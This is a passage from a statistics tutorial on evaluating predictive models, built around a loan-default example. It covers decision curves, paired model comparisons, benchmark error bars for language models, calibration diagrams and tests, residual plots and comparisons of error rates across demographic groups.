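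The chart also has two reference lines. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everybody gives 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125 in the loan example. The model is worth using at a threshold only if its curve lies above both lines there. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, translates these comparisons into simpler checks:

- The model beats flagging nobody if its precision is higher than the threshold. Here 0.40 is higher than 0.20.
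- The model beats flagging everybody if the share of unflagged cases that turn out positive is lower than the threshold. Here 400 / 8,500 = 0.047 is lower than 0.20.

When defaults fall to 1% and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, net benefit at a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.006 − 0.099 × 0.25 = −0.019. The lender would now do better to flag nobody, but the ROC curve does not show this because the model's point on it has not moved. The precision-recall curve would show precision dropping to 0.057, but a reader would have to know that the lender needs at least 0.20.

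The lender should compare the models' decision curves at the threshold, or range of thresholds, that its costs imply. Choosing the threshold where a curve is highest is a common mistake, because the weight on false positives changes with the threshold, so heights at different thresholds are not comparable. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%, and the model beat both reference policies throughout that range.

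The height of a net-benefit curve is also easy to over-interpret, because its maximum is the share of positives. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, compared with the loan model's 0.0375, but it improved less on the best alternative to using a model. Because nearly half of the women had cancer, operating extensively on all of them would have scored 0.43. ADNEX's advantage over this was equivalent to about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 women. The loan model's advantage over its better alternative, flagging nobody, was equivalent to 37.5 per 1,000 applicants.

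At high thresholds, net benefit often shrinks to nearly zero and the lines become hard to tell apart. Hoessly suggests adding a plot of precision against the threshold, with a diagonal line marking where the model does no better than flagging nobody. He also recommends showing sampling uncertainty, for example with bands from a bootstrap, which recalculates the curve on many random resamples of the data. Van Calster and colleagues want intervals on most other results, but they make an exception for net benefit and say the matter is under debate.

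### The STRATOS guidance

In an overview for STRATOS, an initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods, Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They use two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that no set of wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. Second, it should either measure purely statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only the F1 score met neither.

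The ADNEX model illustrates why the first criterion matters. On data from 894 women, its probabilities were too low on average, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected them with a standard adjustment. The strictly proper measures, which only the correct probabilities can maximise, all improved. But accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got markedly worse, so a team that judged by those two measures would have rejected the correction.

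The guidance calls four things essential:

- the AUROC, which for ADNEX was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit shown in a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, such as the violin plot

ROC and precision-recall curves are not on the list. Van Calster and colleagues don't consider it wrong to show them, but in their experience the curves add no useful information beyond the AUROC and a suitable measure of usefulness. They object more strongly to AUPRC because it ignores true negatives, depends on how common the outcome is and has no clear interpretation. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*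 in December 2025, keeps the 32 measures, the results for the two criteria and the four essentials.

The advice is for medicine, but most of the reasoning also applies to lending, where true negatives are good customers who get their loans. There is more reason to show a ROC curve when two models' curves cross, because the AUROC alone wouldn't reveal the crossing. Even then, a decision curve over the lender's range of thresholds would show more directly which model to prefer. A ROC curve is still useful when a team hasn't yet decided what its model will be used for.

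### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose the lender tests a second model on the same 10,000 applicants. The first model is correct for 8,700 of them (87.0%) and the second for 8,750 (87.5%). An analyst plots each accuracy as a bar with a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p) / n), about 0.33 percentage points for both models, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The first model's interval runs from 86.3% to 87.7% and the second's from 86.9% to 88.1%. Because these overlap a good deal, many readers would conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

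That conclusion is wrong because it ignores which applicants each model got right:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 8,520 | 180 |
| First model wrong | 230 | 1,070 |

The models agree on 9,590 applicants, so only the 410 on whom they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the second model would be right in 205 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. It was right in 230, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

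McNemar's test compares the numbers of applicants that only one of the two models classified correctly, here 230 and 180. It divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum, giving z = (230 − 180) / √410 ≈ 2.5 and p ≈ 0.014. If the models were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 1.4% of the time. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate groups of applicants would give z ≈ 1.1 and p ≈ 0.29.

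The separate intervals are correct as far as they go. Each allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually easy or hard applicants. But an easy sample raises both accuracies together and barely affects the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

Here the two models' results on the same cases have a correlation of about 0.82, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.47 to 0.20 percentage points. A better chart would show the difference as a single point at +0.5 with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes zero.

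A model that is reliably more accurate may still be the worse choice. In an extreme case, the 230 applicants whom only the second model classifies correctly could all be good applicants, and the 180 whom only the first classifies correctly could all be defaulters. The second model would then have 420 true positives and 670 false positives, and its net benefit at a threshold of 0.2 would be 0.025, compared with 0.0375 for the first. The lender should run the paired comparison on the measure it cares about, for example by resampling applicants and recalculating both models' net benefit each time.

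### Error bars on benchmark charts

The same problem affects bar charts that compare language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each bar typically shows a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the usual practice is to report one accuracy per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Nine models make 36 pairs, and the more pairs someone compares, the more differences will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

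Miller shows how a chart without error bars can lead to the wrong choice. In his invented example, one model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, while its rival leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and 2.7 points on a multilingual mathematics benchmark. Only the first model's lead is statistically significant, although the rival leads on more benchmarks and by slightly wider margins. The paired confidence intervals for both of the rival's leads include zero, because the coding benchmark has only 164 questions and the multilingual one repeats each question in many languages.

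Later work measured how much pairing helps with real models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of language models. They differ from the loan models in one important way, since a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For two typical models that score around 50% on the 164-question coding benchmark, the smallest statistically significant gap depends on the analysis:

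| Analysis | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Separate errors, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang derives a rule of thumb from these pairs. On many benchmarks, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. A reader of a bar chart can therefore treat a gap as probably real if it is longer than one arm of an ordinary 95% error bar. The two bars stop overlapping only when the gap is about twice that size. The rule is approximate, and a smaller gap would be enough for the loan models, which agree much more often.

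If a chart gives each model a single error bar, the bars cannot be right for every comparison. Two versions of the same model may give nearly identical answers, so a small gap between their scores is meaningful even though the same gap between unrelated models is not. A chart of each model's difference from one baseline has the same weakness when readers compare two of the other models. A grid showing the difference between every pair of models avoids this problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and tries it on six, using 1,497 shared questions.

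Training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds, can make a lead look better supported than it is. Wang describes two training runs scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, in which one line stayed above the other throughout. Every point uses the same 500 tasks, so the chart can't show whether the lead would hold on other tasks, even though the result seems to repeat at every step. A paired analysis of one answer per task gave z = 1.7, short of the usual standard of 1.96. Averaging the answers over five consecutive points in training gave z = 3.5, which confirmed the lead that the chart alone couldn't establish.

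All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Often they are not, because several questions concern the same passage or are variants of one problem. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating related questions as partly redundant. Miller found that it was about three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark, and 1.9 times on the multilingual mathematics benchmark.

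Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what this does to error bars. The test used GSM-Symbolic, in which each school mathematics problem is a template that produces many variants with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying how many templates they came from, and scored one small model on each draw:

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
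|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% |

The error bars were about the same length in every row, so nobody could have seen the problem on a chart. A standard formula explains most of the problem. If each source has m questions, and questions from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten variants per template and a ρ of about 0.74, this factor is about 7.7, so the 100 problems contain about as much information as 13 independent ones.

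The effect is much smaller where questions from one source have less in common. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects, and the project a task comes from accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Even when all 40 tasks in a draw came from a single project, ordinary intervals contained the true score 83% of the time.

Clustered standard errors also fail when there are too few sources to estimate the variation between them. Qiu tried a closely related method, resampling whole sources, and the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single software project. Ordinary intervals, widened using a correlation estimated beforehand from other results, contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated sets. Small benchmarks pose a similar problem even without clusters,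 and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Many published error bars are probably too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a 95% confidence interval calculated from it will contain the true value only about two thirds of the time.

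## Checking predicted probabilities and numerical predictions

The lender's threshold of 0.2 relies on calibrated scores, and a ROC curve can't show whether scores are calibrated. Practitioners usually check this with a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot.

### Building a reliability diagram

A single applicant can't show whether a score of 0.30 was right, since that person either defaults or doesn't. Having 10,000 applicants doesn't help if all their scores differ. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, each score then has a group of one, so its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Analysts therefore group applicants with similar scores:

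1. Sort the applicants by score and divide them into bins.
2. Calculate each bin's mean score and the share of its applicants who defaulted.
3. Plot the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share who defaulted on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.

A point above the diagonal means the model underestimated the risk in that bin, and a point below it means the model overestimated the risk. If the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, with low scores too low and high scores too high, the model's scores are too extreme.

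Suppose one bin holds 200 applicants with a mean score of 0.30, and 74 of them default, a share of 0.37. If 0.30 were correct, the standard error of that share would be √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032. The gap of 0.07 is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The model probably underestimates risk in this bin, where it predicted 60 defaults and 74 occurred.

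Some software plots each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's mean score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against this because scores may be unevenly spread within a bin. For example, if applicants who score between 0 and 0.1 have a mean score of 0.03 and 3% of them default, the model's average prediction for them is correct. Plotting their point at 0.05 puts it below the diagonal and makes the model seem to overestimate their risk.

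### Choosing the bins

Suppose the next bin also holds 200 applicants, with a mean score of 0.36, and 58 of them default (0.29). Its point is 0.07 below the diagonal, while the previous bin's point is 0.07 above it. If the analyst uses wider bins and these two merge, the mean score is 0.33 and 132 of the 400 applicants default, which is also 0.33, so the merged point is exactly on the diagonal.

Narrower bins avoid this kind of cancelling but contain fewer people. With 50 applicants in a bin instead of 200, the standard error doubles to 0.065, so points tend to fall further from the diagonal by chance. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance and recommends tuning the number of bins for each problem. But an analyst who does this can, even unintentionally, choose the number that makes the model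 look best calibrated.

Small changes in the number of bins can greatly alter a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days. The same forecasts produced drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins of equal width.

Bins with equal numbers of cases are a common alternative. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends roughly equal counts, no empty bins and a display of the score distribution beside the plot, so that readers can see which points rest on few cases. Equal counts work less well when scores cluster near zero. In the loan data, 8,500 of the 10,000 applicants score below 0.2, so with ten equal bins only the top one would lie entirely above the lender's threshold. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*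 (2026) handles a similar skew by using roughly equal counts but limiting each bin's width to 0.1. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan found that the instability persists even with equal counts, typically because many cases share the same score at the edge of a bin.

Analysts can avoid bins by fitting a smooth curve to the individual outcomes. The method needs to be flexible, because a plain logistic regression of outcomes on scores can miss a bend. It allows only a straight-line relationship on the log-odds scale, as *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* explains. Common alternatives are loess, which fits many small local regressions, and splines, which join short curves. With these methods, the analyst still has to decide how smooth the curve should be.

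Isotonic regression removes that decision too. It assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the applicants by score and starts with each one in a separate group. Whenever a group has a higher default rate than the next group up, the software merges the two, and it continues until no such pair remains. Suppose five applicants, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes repaid, defaulted, repaid, repaid, defaulted. The second and third merge at a rate of 1/2, which is still higher than the fourth applicant's 0, so all three merge at 1/3. The final rates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1.

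Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call their version of the reliability diagram CORP. Each flat step is a bin, and the algorithm sets the number of bins and their edges, so two analysts with the same data get the same plot. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, the diagram has a step at 0.125 for forecast probabilities between about 0.17 and 0.38. This means it rained on about one in eight of those days, less often than any of those forecasts predicted.

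Isotonic regression assumes that risk rises with the score. If defaults were evenly mixed within the two loan bins above, it would join the bins into one step at 0.33. That is the right correction if the dip from 0.37 to 0.29 was chance, but if applicants who score 0.36 really are safer, the diagram will hide the difference.

### Consistency bars and confidence bands

A reliability diagram should show how far its points could stray by chance. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show this range on the assumption that the model is calibrated. The software draws a random sample of the scores and simulates each applicant's outcome, so that someone who scores 0.30 defaults with probability 0.30. It recalculates the default rate in each bin, repeats the process many times and draws a bar that covers, say, the middle 95%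 of the results. These bars sit around the diagonal. For the bin of 200 applicants, the bar runs from about 0.24 to 0.36, so the observed default rate of 0.37 is just outside it.

A confidence interval is instead centred on the observed rate and is calculated without assuming that the model is calibrated. For the same bin, it runs from about 0.30 to 0.44, which barely excludes the predicted 0.30. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) describes such intervals as the typical addition to a binned plot. The two displays usually lead to similar conclusions about whether a gap could be due to chance, but only the confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true risk. A reader who confuses them could take a consistency bar of 0.24 to 0.36 as the range for the true default rate, although the data support a higher range.

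CORP diagrams can show either a consistency band or a confidence band as a continuous region. To make a confidence band, the software simulates outcomes using the isotonic estimates instead of the model's original scores. Like the error bars on benchmark charts, both bands assume that cases are independent, so they would be too narrow if a factory closure caused many borrowers to default together.

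### Expected calibration error

The commonest single-number summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − mean score|

The bin of 200 applicants adds only 200 / 10,000 × 0.07 = 0.0014 to the ECE. A lender that sets interest rates by score would be undercharging those 200 people, but if every other bin were perfect, the ECE would be too low to worry most people. The plot would show the error in that bin. The ECE also omits the direction of the error because its formula takes absolute values.

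A low ECE does not mean that a model is useful. Lane notes that a model can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall rate for everyone. In the loan data, a score of 0.10 for every applicant would achieve this, but it would tell the lender nothing about who is likely to default.

Chance, by contrast, raises the ECE, because gaps above and below the diagonal both count as errors. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the average absolute gap in a bin of 200 applicants at 0.30 would be about 0.026. With four times as many applicants, the gap would be half as large. The ECE of an unchanged model therefore tends to fall as the test set grows, so it is unsafe to compare values from datasets of different sizes. The ECE also depends strongly on the choice of bins. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a study of methods for correcting probabilities, lists both this dependence and the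 upward bias from chance among the standard criticisms.

Probabilities that are too high for some cases and too low for others can cancel out in both the ECE and the diagram. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) demonstrated this in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* with artificial data in three clusters. The model's probabilities were correct in the first cluster, too high in the second and too low in the third. Where the model gave 0.50, the true probabilities were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73 respectively, which average 0.50 if the clusters contribute equally. The overall diagram was close to the diagonal, while separate diagrams for the second and third clusters were clearly off it.

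This cancelling also occurs with real models. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows a pooled diagram near the diagonal for a model that was underconfident by 0.05 on one type of question and overconfident by 0.22 on another. The first type dominated the average because it had more cases. Separate plots solve the problem if the analyst knows which slices to compare, as with groups of people. For cases where the slices aren't known, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a program to find regions of the data where a model's errors tend to be in the same direction. On the artificial clusters, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they found many hidden errors of this kind, though some combinations of model and benchmark had little more than a uniform bias.

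### What a formal test adds

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) argues for formal tests because an ECE measures the size of the miscalibration but does not show whether chance could explain it. Formal tests also correct for readers' tendency to look first at the worst point on the plot. A gap of 2.2 standard errors is unusual in a bin chosen beforehand, but at least one of ten bins from a perfectly calibrated model would have a gap that large about 27% of the time.

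The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the traditional choice, combines all the bins by squaring each gap, measured in standard errors, and adding up the results. The bin of 200 applicants contributes about 4.7. If the other nine each contributed 1, the average under perfect calibration, the total would be about 13.7. On held-out data with ten bins, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level only if the total exceeds 18.3, so it would not reject here.

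Because this test uses bins, its result can change with them. Spiegelhalter's test does without them. For outcomes y (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and scores c, it calculates

z = Σ(y − c)(1 − 2c) / √(Σ(1 − 2c)² c(1 − c)),

and values beyond about ±1.96 count as evidence of miscalibration. The factor 1 − 2c is positive for scores below 0.5 and negative above it. If a model underestimates risk equally on both sides of 0.5, the errors cancel and z stays near zero, although every point on a reliability diagram would be above the diagonal. Other tests have different gaps. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) warns that calibration tests are not interchangeable, and that one of them, Harrell's unreliability index, can't detect a curved error.

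The result also depends heavily on the amount of data, and a test on a small sample may fail to reject a badly calibrated model. *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain*, a study of patients after lung surgery, reports a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.765 on its validation data and concludes that calibration is excellent. But the model's calibration slope was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.02. The slope should be 1, and it falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.51, and with no other error, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 75%. The data can't rule out an error of that size, so they don't support calling the calibration excellent.

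In a very large sample, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejects models that are good enough to use. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) built three models of the risk of low birth weight and checked them on a million held-out births. The test rejected all three, with p-values of essentially zero. For each model, they also drew a band designed to contain the whole true calibration curve with 95% confidence, assuming only that risk rises with the score. The first model's band contained the diagonal everywhere, and at a predicted risk of 5% it ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. The other two bands excluded the diagonal in places, including predictions above 20% for one model and below 10% for the other.

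Such a band can also support a more useful test. An ordinary test assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, so it can only reject the model or fail to reject it. An inverted test assumes that the model is off by more than some tolerated amount, so rejecting that assumption is positive evidence that the model is good enough. However, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues say that their bands need at least 5,000 cases to be reasonably narrow. The lender's 10,000 would meet that minimum, although the band would be wide at high scores, where there are few applicants.

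### Calibration of the ovarian-tumour model

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, shows how the plot and the numbers work together. Its developers used data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012, and Van Calster and colleagues tested it on the 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. For their correction, they fitted a logistic regression to the same women's outcomes:

| Measure | Ideal | Original (95% interval) | After correction (95% interval) |
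|---|---|---|---|
| Observed / expected cancers | 1 | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.05) |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.091 (0.072 to 0.117) | 0.017 (0.019 to 0.050) |

The original model predicted about 353 malignant tumours, and there were 434. An intercept of 0.81 means that the odds of cancer were on average about 2.2 times what the model estimated, so a woman with an estimated risk of 10% had an actual risk nearer 20%. The slope was close to 1, so the spread of the estimates was about right. The calibration plot, which combined ten equal groups with a loess curve, also showed that the model underestimated risk, since the curve was almost entirely above the diagonal.

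The corrected ratio, intercept and slope are perfect because the regression guarantees this on the data it was fitted to, so they are not evidence that the corrected model would do as well with new patients. In the last row, the ECE of 0.017 is below its own 95% interval, probably because of the upward bias described above. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the women, which adds noise, and noise raises the ECE just as miscalibration does.

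The correction had little effect on the model's usefulness at the 10% threshold. Based on the reported rates, the corrected model flagged about 13 more cancers and 105 more benign tumours. At this threshold, one extra cancer detected offsets nine false positives, so the two changes nearly balanced and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444.

Van Calster and colleagues regard a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool and summary measures as optional. They call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated. They consider calibration less of a concern when the test cases come from the same population as the training data. A lender that tests its model on a random tenth of last year's applicants might therefore see a good plot and still need to check calibration again on next year's applicants.

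### Predictions of quantities

The lender may also want to predict an amount, such as how much it will lose on each of the 1,000 defaulted loans. A predicted-against-actual plot has one point per loan, with the predicted loss on the horizontal axis and the actual loss on the vertical axis. Perfect predictions would lie on the diagonal. The plot is a useful first check, but it makes errors look small when the amounts vary widely. If the vertical axis is 400 pixels tall and covers losses from $0 to $40,000, a $1,000 error puts a point only 10 pixels above or below the diagonal.

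A residual plot shows each residual, the actual value minus the predicted one, against the prediction, with a horizontal line at zero. This removes the diagonal trend, so the vertical axis only has to cover the range of the errors. If they run from −$4,000 to $4,000, a $1,000 error takes up 50 pixels on a plot 400 pixels high. With a good model, the points form a band of even width around zero, with no visible pattern. The horizontal axis should show predictions because residuals plotted against actual losses slope upwards even for a good model. This happens because the largest actual losses include many that were larger than anyone could have predicted.

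The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) suggests plotting the residuals against each input when there are few inputs, and against the predictions when there are many. These plots work poorly for yes-or-no outcomes, because each residual is either 1 minus the score or 0 minus the score, so the points fall on two parallel lines. Averaging the residuals within bins fixes this, and the averages are the vertical gaps in a reliability diagram.

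If the residuals are mostly positive at both ends of the plot and negative in the middle, or the reverse, the model has missed a curved relationship. *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a straight line that predicts cars' fuel economy from their horsepower. The next step is to find the input responsible, then add a squared term, transform the input or use a more flexible model. RESET, a formal test for this problem, checks whether adding powers of the predictions improves the fit. It finds strong evidence of the curve in the car data.

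A funnel shape means the errors are larger for some predictions than for others. The predictions may still be right on average, but a single margin of error, such as "plus or minus $2,000", will be too wide for small losses and too narrow for large ones. An analyst might model the logarithm of the loss, give the noisier cases less weight or report margins that grow with the prediction.

A band of residuals can appear to narrow simply because it contains fewer points, so the analyst should first check how many points there are in each part of the plot. A thousand points from a normal distribution typically extend a little over three standard deviations either side of the mean, while ten extend only about one and a half. Li and colleagues give a simulated example of this effect. The Breusch–Pagan test, which checks whether the size of the errors depends on the inputs, correctly finds no such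 dependence in their example. Plotting the standard deviation of the residuals in successive ranges of the prediction would also show whether their spread really changes.

If a point lies far from the rest, the analyst should check the original record. A loss of $90,000 on a $9,000 loan is probably a typing error, and the lender should correct it. If the value is genuine, the analyst can refit the model without that record to see how much the other predictions change. An unusual case in the training data can also pull the model's prediction towards its own value, leaving a residual so small that the case may not stand out. Software therefore offers a plot of residuals against leverage, which measures how unusual a case's inputs are.

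Some patterns in residuals have no standard description. In another example from Li and colleagues, the plotted residuals spell out a sentence, which any reader would notice at once. RESET does not detect the pattern. The Breusch–Pagan test and the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether residuals follow a normal distribution, would both reject the model, but the analyst could not work out from either result what the pattern looks like.

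The autovi software uses a neural network to read residual plots. The network rates how strong the visible pattern in a plot is, then rates 100 plots simulated as if the model being tested were correct. The p-value is the share of simulated plots rated at least as high as the real one. For a straight line that predicts cars' stopping distances from their speed, the real plot was rated 3.16 and the simulated plots averaged 1.27, giving a p-value of about 0.04. In simulations described in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), the network was more sensitive than human readers but less sensitive than conventional tests. It was trained with only linear regressions with normally distributed errors as the correct case, so a lender with another kind of model would have to supply its own way of simulating correct plots, and possibly a different network.

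## Comparing outcomes across groups of people

Analysts comparing a model's results between groups of people have to choose carefully which rate to plot, because each rate measures a different harm and two correct charts of the same model can support opposite conclusions.

### From a harm to a chart

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the groups, such as age bands or sexes.
2. Decide what harm the model could do to the people in them.
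3. Choose the rate that measures that harm.
4. Plot the rate for each group, with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the comparison at other thresholds.

The lender's model harms people who would have repaid their loans when it flags them and they lose the loan. The false positive rate measures how often it flags such people. The model may also harm people who go on to default, if it doesn't flag them and they take on a debt they can't pay. Recall measures the share of these people it flags.

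Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out three widely used criteria:

- Demographic parity compares the share of each group that receives a given decision. The lender would have to flag the same share of both groups.
- Equalised odds compares recall and the false positive rate, and requires both to be equal.
- Equal opportunity makes the comparison only among people with the "advantaged" outcome, which in lending is repaying. People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

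Equal opportunity is easy to misapply. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the positive outcome, so their definition requires equal true positive rates. The loan model treats default as the positive outcome, so the same criterion requires equal false positive rates. An analyst who copies the formula without checking how the data are coded will compare recall among defaulters instead of how often each group's applicants who would have repaid are refused loans.

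Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups default at different rates.

### The loan example by group

Suppose the 10,000 held-out applicants belong to two groups:

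| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| True positives | 430 | 170 |
| False negatives | 270 | 130 |
| False positives | 620 | 280 |
| True negatives | 6,680 | 1,420 |

At the threshold of 0.2, these counts give the following rates:

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Size of gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.131 | 0.225 | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) |
| Recall | 0.614 | 0.567 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.11) |
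| False positive rate | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| Precision | 0.410 | 0.378 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |

The data support a real gap between the groups in the false positive rate but not in recall, although both gaps look real on a bar chart without intervals. Recall is calculated only from people who defaulted, and group B has 300 of them. The false positive rate is calculated from people who did not default, 1,700 in group B and 7,300 in group A. Because the groups contain different people, the estimates are unpaired, and the standard error of each gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 0.034 for recall and 0.010 for the false positive rate.

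The groups may differ in recall even if the interval includes zero. The share of defaulters the model catches could be 11 percentage points lower in group B, and a lender that would consider such a gap serious needs more data to rule it out.

The choice of axis also affects how large the difference between groups looks. If the vertical axis starts at 0.5 instead of zero, group A's recall bar is 1.7 times as tall as group B's, although the rates differ by only 8%. Replacing a rate with its complement has a similar effect. Group B's false positive bar is almost twice as tall as group A's, but if the analyst plots the share of good applicants whom the model correctly does not flag, the bars are at 0.915 for group A and 0.835 for group B, a difference of only 9%.

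These gaps all apply at a threshold of 0.2. To see the gaps at other thresholds, an analyst can plot each group's false positive rate as a line against the threshold. An ROC curve for each group is less helpful here because the same threshold usually falls at a different point on each curve.

### Small groups

Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can hide a problem that affects people with a particular combination of attributes. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that is between 66.6% and 72.2% accurate for every group defined by a single attribute, but as low as 40% accurate for some combinations. The paper also cites *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. These systems were about 90% accurate overall, but accuracy ranged from as low as 65% for darker-skinned women to nearly 100% for lighter-skinned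 men.

Combining attributes quickly leaves little data in each group. Six age bands, two sexes and five regions make 60 groups, with an average of about 17 of the lender's 1,000 defaulters in each. Suppose the model catches 11 of the 25 defaulters among group B applicants under 25. Recall is 0.44, so the bar would look short. But the 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method because the sample is small, runs from about 0.27 to 0.63 and includes the overall recall of 0.60. With 60 bars on the chart, a few would also look this bad by chance.

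Analysts have several ways to narrow a group's wide confidence interval, and each has a drawback. For example, they can pool the group with a similar one, such as applicants aged 25 to 34, but the combined figure may hide the problem they were looking for.

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together and pulls each estimate towards the average, moving the estimates for the smallest groups most. The software sets the strength of the pull from how much the groups vary. If it gave group B's average the weight of 50 defaulters, the estimate for the young applicants would become (25 × 0.44 + 50 × 0.567) / 75 = 0.52. This makes the analyst less likely to mistake noise for a real difference. But if the model being tested really catches only 44% of these defaulters, the new estimate understates the shortfall from group B's average by two thirds.

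Collecting more data avoids both problems but may be slow. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 would require about 380 defaulters. If 15% of these applicants default, the lender needs outcomes for about 2,500 applicants, more than there are in group B.

Some tools hide results for small groups. This keeps people from reading too much into small samples, but it also prevents them from checking the model's results for the smallest minorities. One such tool, FairAware, originally showed a warning beside the figures, but its designers switched to hiding the figures after people in a pilot didn't notice the warning.

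### Moving the thresholds

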